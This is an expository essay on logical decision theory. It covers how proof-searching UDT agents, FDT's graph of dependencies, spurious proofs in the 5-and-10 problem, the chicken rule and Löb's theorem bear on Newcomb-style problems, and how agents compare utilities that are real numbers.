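Proof search does not let the agent recognise every predictor, however. Suppose agent2() is a single line that returns a constant. If the line is "return 1", the agent easily proves that box B holds a million, so that taking one box leads to 1,000,000 and taking both leads to 1,001,000. It returns 2, so the prediction is wrong. If the line is "return 2", the agent proves that box B is empty, takes both boxes and gets 1,000. So the only constant predictor that is correct is the one that leaves box B empty. The agent does better when agent2() is its own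 long search with the variables renamed. It can then prove that the two searches return the same value, but a proof of what that value is would ordinarily have to retrace the whole search, which would exceed the length limit.

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* considers a predictor with the agent's own code but much less computing time. It suggests that the agent start with small budgets and raise them gradually, in the hope of proving that the predictor matches it before learning the prediction.

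Small differences between two agents can also make the link hard to prove. Two identical agents in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma can prove that they act alike. If their payoffs differ slightly, so do their programs, and each must work out what the other's search will lead to. Slepnev pointed out that each must then prove that the other will not find a better-looking proof, which again amounts to proving the theory consistent.

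Imagine a program that counts the days forever and keeps a score, which starts at 0. Each day it adds 1 to the score only if the score is below 3 × agent(). Let the outcome be the highest score the program ever reaches. With 1 in place of agent(), a simulation shows 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, but however long it runs, it doesn't prove that the score will stay at 3. We can't wait for the program to repeat an earlier state either, because the day keeps changing. A short proof by induction shows that the highest score is 3, since a score of at most 3 today is at most 3 tomorrow. For action 2, the highest score is 6.

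Simulating an outcome requires code to run, and many definitions of outcomes don't provide any. Newton's laws applied to a falling body are a simple example. A reader brought up the laws in a comment under Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*.

### The landing speed of a falling body

Suppose the agent releases a small weight above the ground and wants it to land as fast as possible. Action 1 releases it from 5 metres and action 2 from 20 metres. There is no air resistance, and gravity accelerates the weight downwards at 10 metres per second every second. Let h be the starting height and y(t) the height after t seconds. Working in ZFC, the agent has the axiom α(A) for its own action together with

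$$\begin{aligned}
&\alpha(1)\Rightarrow h=5 &\qquad &\alpha(2)\Rightarrow h=20\\
&y(0)=h,\quad y'(0)=0 &\qquad &y''(t)=-10\ \text{ until landing}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here y′ is the velocity, which is negative when the weight moves down, and y″ is the rate at which the velocity changes. The last formula is a differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes without giving the quantity itself. The outcome O is the speed, the size of y′, when y first equals 0. The weight must reach this point, the ground, because it moves down faster and faster.

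A simulator has to advance the weight in small steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, it might add the current velocity times 0.1 to the height and then subtract 1 from the velocity. From 5 metres, the simulated weight is half a metre above ground after ten steps and half a metre below ground after eleven, when its speed is 11. From 20 metres, it passes the ground at the twenty-first step with a speed of 21. These numbers are wrong, although they rank the actions correctly. Smaller steps give more accurate numbers, but the agent needs a theorem about the equation to know how accurate they are.

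Conservation of energy gives the exact answer without following the fall. For each kilogram of the weight, the energy of motion plus the energy of height is

$$E(t)=\tfrac12\,y'(t)^2+10\,y(t).$$

Its rate of change is y′(t)·y″(t) + 10·y′(t). Since y″ = −10, the two terms cancel and E never changes. At the start the weight is at rest, so E = 10h. At the ground its height is zero, so E = ½O². Setting these equal gives O² = 20h, which is 100 for the lower release and 400 for the higher one. The agent has proved

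$$A=1\Rightarrow O=10,\qquad A=2\Rightarrow O=20,$$

with speeds in metres per second, and it returns 2.

Free fall is simple enough that the agent could also have solved the equation and found the height at every moment. The energy argument still works when that is difficult. If the weight slid down a frictionless ramp with a complicated curve that always sloped downhill, its position over time might have no neat formula. It would still reach the ground at 10 or 20 metres per second, and the proof would hardly change.

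### A graph with a node for the decision function

In functional decision theory, the agent instead supposes that its decision function returns a particular output, such as 2, and works out what it should expect. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to do this with an operation that takes any logical statement and returns the agent's probabilities as they would be if the statement were true. They did not know how to define such an operation, so they used a graph of dependencies, adapting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of causes.

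In Pearl's graphs each node is a variable, and arrows lead from each variable to those that depend on it. To ask what an act would bring about, one sets its node to a value by hand, ignores the arrows into that node and recalculates everything downstream. Pearl writes this operation as "do". A causal agent applies it to the node for its physical act. An FDT agent applies it to a node for the output of its decision function:

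$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\underline{\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)}=a)\big).$$

P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the result. 𝔼 is the expected value, and "argmax" picks the action a that makes it largest. The underlined expression names a node in the graph. The agent can have a node for its output without knowing the output, just as it can write "the thousandth prime" before calculating that number.

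In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function node to both the act and the prediction. A separate node represents whether the predictor is accurate this time, which has probability 0.99. If the agent sets the function node to "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it sets the node to "both boxes", box B is full only when the predictor errs, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. A causal agent changes only the node for the act, which does not affect the prediction, so it takes both.

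An FDT agent can work out that it will take one box, and therefore that box B is almost certainly full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives it no reason to take both, because it doesn't hold the contents of the box fixed when it considers its options. To imagine taking both boxes, it has to imagine its function returning a different output, and according to the graph, box B would then probably be empty.

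Proof search can produce the same two amounts. Let U be 0.99 times the payment when the predictor is right plus 0.01 times the payment when she is wrong. Then short proofs give A = 1 ⇒ U = 990,000 and A = 2 ⇒ U = 11,000. A proof-searching agent must prove that the prediction depends on its decision from the definitions of the two programs, whereas FDT takes this dependence as part of its input, in the form of an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical ones. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. *Controlling Constant Programs* aimed to leave the discovery of this dependence to the agent instead of including it in the problem statement.

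Levinstein and Soares's statement of FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) still relies on subjunctive dependence. In a draft of the paper, they grant that the theory has new conceptual problems.

### What each method leaves unsolved

A counterpossible is a question about what would follow from something logically impossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That answer would seem just as reasonable if someone proved that P and NP differ. Formally, though, anything follows from a falsehood, so no answer would be better than another. An agent with fixed code faces a similar problem whenever it considers an action it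 won't take.

Soares and Fallenstein compare a search for proofs with a graph that has a node for the agent's algorithm, much like the graph FDT later used. To build the graph, somebody has to find the algorithm among the transistors or neurons that carry it out, and recognise it when an opponent runs it in another programming language or deliberately obscures it. The graph also has to include inexact copies. For example, if an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. It is even harder to say what should change when other agents act on rough models of the agent without containing its code.

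Proof search does not require drawing the graph, because the environment is an algorithm that contains the agent. A proof that an action leads to an outcome must account for every relevant copy of the agent, so nobody needs to locate the copies beforehand.

Soares and Fallenstein's search goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that some action leads to it, and it returns the first such action. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, the possible payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. No action provably leads to 3, since the two players always act alike. Cooperation provably leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. Unlike Slepnev's search, this one has no limit on proof length, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program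 halts. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, and the definition need not be practical.

Missing or misleading proofs are a bigger problem. If the outcome depends on chance, there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome. Taking U to be an average, as above, helps when the definition states the chances, but it often doesn't state them. Replacing proofs with probabilities would bring back the question of how to suppose something that is certainly false. PA may also be too weak to prove what is needed, especially when other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

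Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the extended version of the paper, adds a game that Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and an agent that can fully predict the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to foresee any choice, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply. The agent earns less because it predicts better, as it does against the one-line predictor in Newcomb's problem.

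Proof search can also recommend the wrong action for other programs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the search is used to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. A search that checks Med before High therefore recommends Med. If PA is consistent, Soares and Fallenstein's search does not make this mistake when it evaluates itself, but Slepnev had already warned that an agent reasoning about another agent in this way would fail badly.

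A graph gives the right answer here because an intervention overrides the program's code instead of using it as a premise. Setting the program's node to Med changes the payoff to 2, and nothing else follows. But this works only because someone has already decided which parts of the world should change along with the node. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls the proof-based version "more complete (although still ultimately unsatisfactory)". That advantage matters a good deal for axiomatic outcomes, since the proof about the falling weight needed only the definitions, while a graph would have needed someone to work out the two landing speeds first.

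### Schwarz's objections to impossible suppositions

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his critical referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Much of the report is about whether FDT's recommendations are rational at all, but part of it is about how the agent is supposed to work out the consequences of an output that its function does not produce.

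Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. In such arguments, whatever follows from the supposition counts as what would be true. If FDT's suppositions work like this, an agent whose function returns "one box" can conclude that if it returned "both", box B would be empty, but also that the box would contain a million, or a round square.

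Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They argue that mathematicians can think sensibly about the twin prime conjecture being false without knowing whether that is contradictory. FDT also only has to handle some impossible suppositions, those in questions like "How would this predictor's prediction change if my function returned something else?", which people answer fairly well.

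Slepnev's agent handles Schwarz's objection more directly. If agent() returns 1, any statement follows from "agent() returns 2". But to derive arbitrary statements this way, the agent would need a proof that it does not return 2, and in Newcomb's problem it can't find one in time. It can still prove what each action leads to. FDT has no similar protection, since its agent may be almost certain what it will do and must still suppose that it does something else.

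Schwarz also argues that an impossible supposition makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. When the agent supposes that its function returns 2, it remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function does not return 2. It is then certain of the axioms but not of something they imply, which the ordinary laws of probability forbid. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT. Joyce showed that any agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions maximises expected utility, and one condition is that suppositions keep probabilities coherent.

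Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose something possible: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor studied the function the agent really has, so the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently, which is the original impossible supposition. If the predictor is human, Schwarz could answer that she would have studied a different agent and so made a different prediction. That answer helps less with world2(), because the code of agent2() is part of the world's definition and can't adapt to an imaginary agent.

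Schwarz's remaining worry is about what stays fixed when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different answer to a decision problem. If FDT's answer to a second problem changes too, FDT might recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of another act in the second.

A reader of Schwarz's post illustrated this with an aircraft. Three identical autopilots send commands to the same controls, and a circuit follows the majority. Causal reasoning gives each autopilot little guidance, because the other two will outvote it. FDT takes into account that all three will issue the same command. But the same function has been issuing commands many times a second since take-off. The reader argued that supposing a different command now requires supposing different commands in the past, which would contradict the autopilot's instrument readings.

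In the formula, the node includes the observations x, so runs with different instrument readings have different nodes, and changing one node need not change the others. Whether it does depends on the arrows between the nodes, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for drawing them.

The lack of a rule also left a dispute over another of Schwarz's cases unresolved. Someone is deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make them miserable, but they have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person would probably not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells them to have a child. In 2022 a commenter replied that the father's existence did not depend on his decision in the same way, so the two decisions are different and need not match. Schwarz answered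 that the person only has to think it likely that their father faced the same choice, and asked for a proper application of FDT to the case. That would require specifying whether the graph has an arrow from the person's decision function to the father's choice.

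## Keeping worthless proofs from deciding the action

Slepnev's agent chooses well only if its search is long enough to reach a correct statement about each action. A very simple world shows what can happen to an agent that stops earlier:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Action 1 yields a utility of 5 and action 2 yields 10. Let A be the agent's action and U the utility it gets, and suppose the agent stops searching once it has proved one moral argument for each action. It first proves the correct moral argument A = 1 ⇒ U = 5. It then proves that it does not take action 2. From this it derives A = 2 ⇒ U = 0, so it compares 5 with 0 and takes action 1.

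The agent has made no logical mistake. Both of its statements are true, because it doesn't take action 2. But the proof of the second is spurious, because it depends on the agent taking the other action. This is usually called the 5-and-10 problem.

Any agent that learns its own action or the actual outcome too early risks letting a worthless proof decide its action, because its theory S then assigns every value to the action it does not take. The order of the agent's search determines which value it finds first.

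The agent would do better if it could recognise and discard spurious proofs. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested treating a statement as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or to prove its "then" part. Slepnev replied that someone could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so this test would depend on details that have nothing to do with the decision.

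Others suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that it can never rule out an action. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor has a copy of the agent. If the agent and its copy randomise independently, the result is something like causal decision theory. If they share one source of randomness, whoever set up the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are.

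### How a spurious proof makes itself true

Spurious proofs can turn up even though the agent first has to prove that it won't take the better action. Knowledge of its own search can be enough for it to prove this, because of Löb's theorem. For any theory S that includes PA, if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, uses the theorem to derive the failure. Suppose the agent reasons in PA and knows that A = 2 ⇒ U = 0 is the first statement about action 2 that its search will try. Then PA can prove each of these steps:

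1. The search finds A = 1 ⇒ U = 5.
2. If PA proves A = 1, it also proves A ≠ 2, and hence A = 2 ⇒ U = 0.
3. In that case, the search finds A = 2 ⇒ U = 0 before any other statement about action 2.
4. The agent then compares 5 with 0 and takes action 1.

So PA proves "if PA proves A = 1, then A = 1". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 1, and the agent takes the 5. The argument needs the third step to show that if a proof exists, the agent finds it.

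In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, had already constructed an agent that fails this way. It faces the same choice between 5 and 10, but a separate program, Q, gives it a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. Q searches all proofs for one that proves statement X: "If the agent takes action 1, then U = 5, and if it does not, then U is at most 5."

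S proves X, even though X looks false because action 2 pays 10. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q finds it, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, and X is true. The second half of X is true because its "if" part is false. S can prove each of these steps, so S proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent receives this valid proof and takes action 1, which pays 5.

In a comment, Nesov explained that Q is dangerous because it ignores every proof except the spurious one and the agent acts on what it finds. A normal search accepts any proof, but cousin_it pointed out that it could still go wrong by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before paying the 10. The correct proof about action 2 has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious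 one first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly, but only because of the spurious proof.

The same can happen with probabilities. A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent relies on a module that assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true, so scoring the module by how often it assigns high probability to false statements would not expose the fault.

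### A decision rule among the axioms

The reader who wanted to make the decision rule an axiom had written all of Newcomb's problem as three axioms. With 1 for taking one box, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{(1)}\quad A=1\ \text{ or }\ A=2\\
&\text{(2)}\quad (A=1\ \text{and}\ O=1{,}000{,}000)\ \text{ or }\ (A=2\ \text{and}\ O=1{,}000)\\
&\text{(3)}\quad \big[(A=a\Rightarrow O=u)\ \text{and}\ (A=b\Rightarrow O=v)\ \text{and}\ u>v\big]\Rightarrow A\neq b,
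\end{aligned}$$

where the third holds for all a, b, u and v. It is the decision rule, and it makes the theory contradict itself.

Having the agent stop once it derives A = 1, as the reader expected, does not repair the third axiom, which is false in any world where the agent leaves an action untaken. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000. Then "A = 2 ⇒ O = 1,000,001" is true because its "if" part is false, and the axiom wrongly implies that the agent does not take one box. A sensible rule would compare the actions using implications that are *provable*, not merely true.

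Nesov wanted to keep the decision rule outside the theory. He also objected to the second axiom because it states how the outcome depends on the action, and the agent is supposed to work out that dependence for itself.

The reader tried two repairs. One changed the third axiom so that its conclusion was about a new constant, FinalA, the action the agent really takes. The reader immediately saw that this was weak, because the payment depends on the real action and so the second axiom should be about FinalA too. The other repair described all possible agents. Any agent that takes one box receives 1,000,000, any agent that takes both receives 1,000, and our agent does what the best-paid agent does. This seems to avoid the contradiction, but it again assumes the dependence that the agent was meant to discover.

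### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy changes the agent program but not the axioms. Before comparing outcomes, the agent checks whether S proves A ≠ a for any action a, and if so, it takes that action immediately. Nesov came up with this chicken rule in 2011 and phrased it as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". People also call it playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses.

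If S is sound, the agent never carries out this threat. If S proved A ≠ 2, the agent would take action 2, and S would have proved a falsehood. So a sound S never proves that the agent will not take a particular action, which is the proof that a spurious argument would need to start from.

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the rule with a halting oracle. To learn whether S proves a statement, the agent asks whether a program that searches all proofs for it would ever stop. It therefore needs no limit on the length of proofs. It decides in three steps:

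1. If S proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. For each action a, find a value u such that S proves A = a ⇒ U = u. If some action has no such value, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest value.

Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box when the world program calls agent() for both the prediction and the choice.

**Lemma 1.** *S proves both A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000.* They follow from the world's code alone.

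**Lemma 2.** *If S is sound, it proves no other value for either action.* Suppose S proved A = 1 ⇒ U = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this means that A = 1 implies 42 = 1,000,000, so S proves A ≠ 1. The first step then makes the agent take an action that S has proved it does not take, so S is unsound. The proof for action 2 is the same.

The second step therefore finds exactly the two values in Lemma 1, and the agent takes one box.

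The post originally said that S would be inconsistent in the proof of Lemma 2, but a reader pointed out that it would only be unsound. Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1. If S proves A ≠ 1, the agent takes action 1 unless S also proves A ≠ 2. To contradict itself by proving A = 1, S would have to prove that it does not prove A ≠ 2. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that any statement is unprovable in S would prove that S is consistent, which S cannot do.

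For the same reason, S cannot prove Lemma 2, but if S is PA, the whole argument should go through in ZFC.

Another reader suggested a milder rule, under which the agent ignores any action that S proves it won't take and picks the best of the others. Nesov objected that this would let S determine the action. If S happened to prove A = 1, the agent would take action 1 whatever its outcome.

### Doing without the oracle

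A version from March 2012 works as an ordinary program, without a halting oracle or a proof limit fixed in advance. The agent first searches until it has a moral argument for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof it used. The agent then checks all proofs shorter than 10^L. If one shows that A ≠ a for some action a, the agent takes a. Otherwise it takes the action with the best value from the first search.

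Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem this agent first found a spurious proof of A = 2 ⇒ U = 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably greater than the length of the world's code. A search of up to 10^L steps is then long enough to find the correct proof of A = 2 ⇒ U = 10 and combine the two into a proof of A ≠ 2. The agent would then take an action that S proves it does not take. Because the agent is now a program that halts, S also proves which action it takes, which would make S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, the agent never finds the spurious proof first.

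One reader asked why the second search goes so far, since L + 1 seemed enough. Slepnev agreed that it probably would be in practice, but said the larger bound makes results about the agent easier to prove. Nesov added that with the larger bound, any competing statement about an action would need a much longer proof. If its proof were only slightly longer than the first, the choice between them would be in doubt.

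The agent can still fail if the correct proof is more than exponentially longer than a spurious one. The guarantee also depends on how the world program is written, so it may not hold for another program that returns the same value.

### Agents as sentences of arithmetic

The agent need not be a program for the chicken rule to make sense. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, defined one by a formula of arithmetic. The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. According to this lemma, for any formula with a blank for a number, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the formula with the sentence's own code number in the blank. With 1 for "cooperate" and 2 for "defect", the definition amounts to this:

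- If PA proves A = 1, then A = 2.
- Otherwise, if PA proves A = 2, then A = 1.
- Otherwise, if there are numbers u > v such that PA proves A = 1 ⇒ U = u and A = 2 ⇒ U = v, then A = 1.
- Otherwise, A = 2.

The first two lines are the chicken rule, and Nisan worked out how much we must assume about PA to show that they never apply. If PA proved A = 1, it could also prove that the first line applies and hence that A = 2, so it would be inconsistent. If PA proved A = 2, the second line would give A = 1 unless the first line applied. PA needs the extra axiom "PA is consistent" to rule out the first line, so PA plus that axiom would be inconsistent. The first two lines therefore never apply if PA plus that axiom is consistent, which is a much weaker assumption than the soundness of PA.

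Under this assumption, Nisan showed that the agent takes action 1 exactly when action 1 gives more utility than action 2, and that it cooperates with itself in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Because the definition treats the two actions differently, it was not obvious that the agent would still cooperate if their names were swapped. Nisan first conjectured that it would, and later proved it in a comment.

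The formula defines this agent's decision, but no program computes it, because no program can tell in general whether PA proves a statement.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* gives an even shorter definition, for an agent that is offered chocolate. The sentence A is true if the agent says yes, the sentence U is true if it gets the chocolate, and A is defined as "PA proves that A implies U". If saying yes brings chocolate, U is equivalent to A. PA proves that A implies A, so both sentences are true.

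Now suppose saying no brings the chocolate, so U is equivalent to "not A". Then A is true only if PA proves that A implies "not A", which is the same as proving "not A". PA can't prove this if it is consistent, so A is false and the agent gets the chocolate again.

This definition has no separate chicken rule and doesn't need one, because the order of the search has the same effect. In Newcomb's problem, Slepnev's agent goes through the possible results from best to worst, starting with the contents of both boxes with box B full. It first checks whether taking one box provably leads to this result. If PA proved that the agent does not take one box, then taking one box would provably lead to anything, including this result, and the agent would take one box. Soares and Fallenstein's search goes through outcomes in the same order.

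*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* generalises this design and points out that the design need not eliminate every spurious proof. When the agent acts on a statement A = a ⇒ U = u, it makes the "if" part true, so a sound theory guarantees that it gets u. The agent also tries better outcomes before worse ones. A comment under the post adds that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or proves nothing spurious. If the theory proved A ≠ a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome, and the agent would then act on that statement or on another with the same outcome.

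The post uses provability logic, a simplified system in which □φ means "PA proves φ". *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate the oracle agent into this system, using a world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. The main advantage of provability logic is that a program can decide which of its statements are theorems, which no program can do for PA. In a definition proposed under the first post, the agent's formulas may mention actions and outcomes only inside boxes. This restriction doesn't apply to the world's formulas, because the world can run the agent but the agent can only reason about the world.

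Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents, starting with the best outcome is also necessary. Such an agent uses an oracle and tries the possible values for each action in a known order. It assigns each action either the true value or the first value it tried. If it accepts a false value for an action, PA must prove that it does not take that action, which makes the first value it tried provable too.

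In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that first tries 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 takes the 5. If it first tries a value higher than any it could actually get for both actions, it takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen showed that only this strategy, or starting with the highest possible value if there is one, guarantees the best action when the designer doesn't know the true values.

### Remaining problems with the chicken rule

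The agent never uses the chicken rule if PA is sound, but the rule still affects what the agent can prove. In the models of PA where "PA is inconsistent" is true, PA "proves" everything, so the rule makes the agent take whichever action it checks first. Any moral argument that PA proves must also be true in these models.

A problem raised in 2013 concerns two agents in a prisoner's dilemma that differ only in which action they check first. One starts with cooperation and the other with defection. In a model where PA is inconsistent, the first agent cooperates and the second defects. PA therefore can't prove that they act alike, and the first agent can't prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, even though neither agent ever uses the rule that makes them differ in that model.

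Problems can also arise with a single agent. Suppose action 2 yields a utility of 5 and action 1 yields 10, except that action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it. If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 would get 10. But the agent takes action 1 only in models where the chicken rule makes it do so, and in those models it gets 0. PA therefore proves A = 1 ⇒ U = 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

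*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a related example where action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 ⇒ U = 10, and action 2 otherwise. If the agent takes action 1, PA proves both A = 1 ⇒ U = 10 and A = 1, so it proves U = 10 and hence its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves A = 1 ⇒ U = 0.

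The agent takes the 5, although PA is consistent and action 1 yields 10. The chicken rule would not have helped, because the proof never shows that the agent avoids action 1. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that action 1 would not really lead to 0. An agent of the same design that reasoned in ZFC would take the 10, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

Changing the theory does not help with the decision problems that provability logicians in these discussions called "evil". For any agent program, one can write a world that computes what that program does there, then gives 5 to an agent that does the same and 10 to one that does something else. The payoff depends only on the agent's action, so this world isn't unfair in the way that a world that inspects code is. The chosen program still gets 5, while a one-line program that returns the other action gets 10.

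Benson-Tilsen found the chicken rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and noted that an agent able to rewrite its code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The natural counterpart is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one formal framework this may only make the probability infinitesimal.

A 2023 proposal for functional decision theory returned to the idea of threatening to do the impossible. A reply noted that the chicken rule had addressed spurious proofs in 2011 and that the formulation in provability logic no longer needed the rule. It added that a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length also makes the oracle unnecessary.

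### What changes for an axiomatic outcome

Most of these proofs still work when a set of axioms defines the outcome O, because the chicken rule is about the action, which is still a program's output. Lemma 1 becomes a derivation from the outcome axioms, such as the proof that action 1 lights every lamp in the endless row and action 2 lights only the even ones.

Lemma 2 needs more care because its proof relies on S being able to prove that 42 and 1,000,000 are different. S can also prove that the set of all whole numbers differs from the set of even numbers, but it can't decide whether some other pairs of descriptions name the same thing. S may then prove two differently described outcomes for one action without ever proving that the agent does not take it. The search from the best outcome down also requires a best outcome, which may not exist when outcomes are real-valued.

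The outcome axioms now belong to S, so a false one can trigger the chicken rule. Suppose the agent prefers more lamps to be lit, and someone who expects it to return 1 adds the axiom "lamp 7 is lit". If the agent returned 2, only even lamps would be lit, so S now proves A ≠ 2. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 2. Lamp 7 stays dark, so the axiom is false, though it would have been true if the agent had followed its preferences.

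*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a similar case, in which an agent pictures the number it is about to choose and a brain scan shows that it will choose 5. If the agent received the scan as an axiom, the chicken rule would make it choose 10 instead, contradicting the scan. Adding correct information about what will happen can trigger the rule in this way, but a definition of O that leaves every action open can't.

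The chicken rule also doesn't help when false axioms leave every action open. The agent that accepted "PA is inconsistent" got 0 instead of 100, a mistake that only true axioms prevent. The chicken rule would not have changed this result, because S never proves that this agent avoids either action.

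## Comparing outcomes that are real numbers

Most of the agents described so far end by taking the action with the highest utility they have found. This is easy when utilities are whole numbers. The falling weight's landing speeds, 10 and 20 metres per second, were whole numbers only because the release heights were convenient. From 6 metres it would land at √120 metres per second. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post of 29 January 2012, points out that the final step, choosing the highest utility, can fail when utilities are real numbers, and proposes a fix.

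### Why real numbers are hard to compare

A fraction has a standard name, its form in lowest terms, and anyone can compare two fractions by cross-multiplying, but real numbers have no standard names. For example, π is both the circumference of a circle of diameter 1 and the sum of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …. An agent that proves U equals the circumference under action 1 and the sum of the series under action 2 still has to discover that the two actions give the same value of U.

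It could try comparing digits, but a program working with digits can get stuck even on simple arithmetic. *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* (Crook and Pauly, 2021) mentions that no program can multiply by 3 in decimal notation. If a number starts 0.3333, three times that number might start with 0.9 or with 1.0, and as long as more 3s arrive, the program can't print even the first digit. Computable analysis, the study of computation with real numbers, therefore represents a real number by an endless list of fractions, where the n-th fraction is within 2⁻ⁿ of the number.

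With this representation, a program can confirm that one real is larger than another by computing successive approximations of both until the n-th approximations differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. It eventually halts if the numbers differ but runs forever if they are equal.

No algorithm can always determine whether two computable reals are equal. Take any program P, and let r be 2⁻ⁿ if P halts after n steps and 0 if it never halts. Running P for k steps is enough to find r to within 2⁻ᵏ, so r is computable. But r = 0 exactly when P never halts, so a program that could decide whether two computable reals are equal would solve the halting problem.

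A halting oracle can decide whether two computable reals are equal, because it can determine whether a search for a difference between them would ever end. It can't do this for all reals computed by programs with access to the same oracle, and the world program in the halting-oracle model has that access. The 2012 post says that equality is undecidable even with an oracle, which is not true for computable reals.

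The order of two reals may also depend on what the agent does. Suppose S proves A = 1 ⇒ U = r and A = 2 ⇒ U = s, where r is defined as 10/A and s as 3A. If the agent takes action 1, r is 10 and s is 3. If it takes action 2, r is 5 and s is 6. The agent therefore can't choose by asking whether r is larger than s. It should compare 10, the value of r under action 1, with 6, the value of s under action 2. The dependence is obvious here, but it would be harder to spot if the definitions used agent2() in place of A. This problem doesn't arise with fractions in lowest terms, because their values don't depend on the action.

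### Proving lower bounds

The post's repair is to look for proofs of

$$A=a\Rightarrow U\ge u,$$

where u is a fraction in lowest terms. The agent searches for t steps and then takes the action from the statement with the largest u. This is essentially Slepnev's first agent with "at least" in place of "equals".

Suppose the largest bound the agent finds is u, for action a. The agent takes a, so the "if" part of A = a ⇒ U ≥ u is true. If S is sound, U is therefore at least u. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds A = 1 ⇒ U ≥ 1,000,000. The agent must then receive at least 1,000,000, which is possible only if it takes one box.

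Consistency is enough if a program can approximate U, because that program would eventually expose a bound that was too high.

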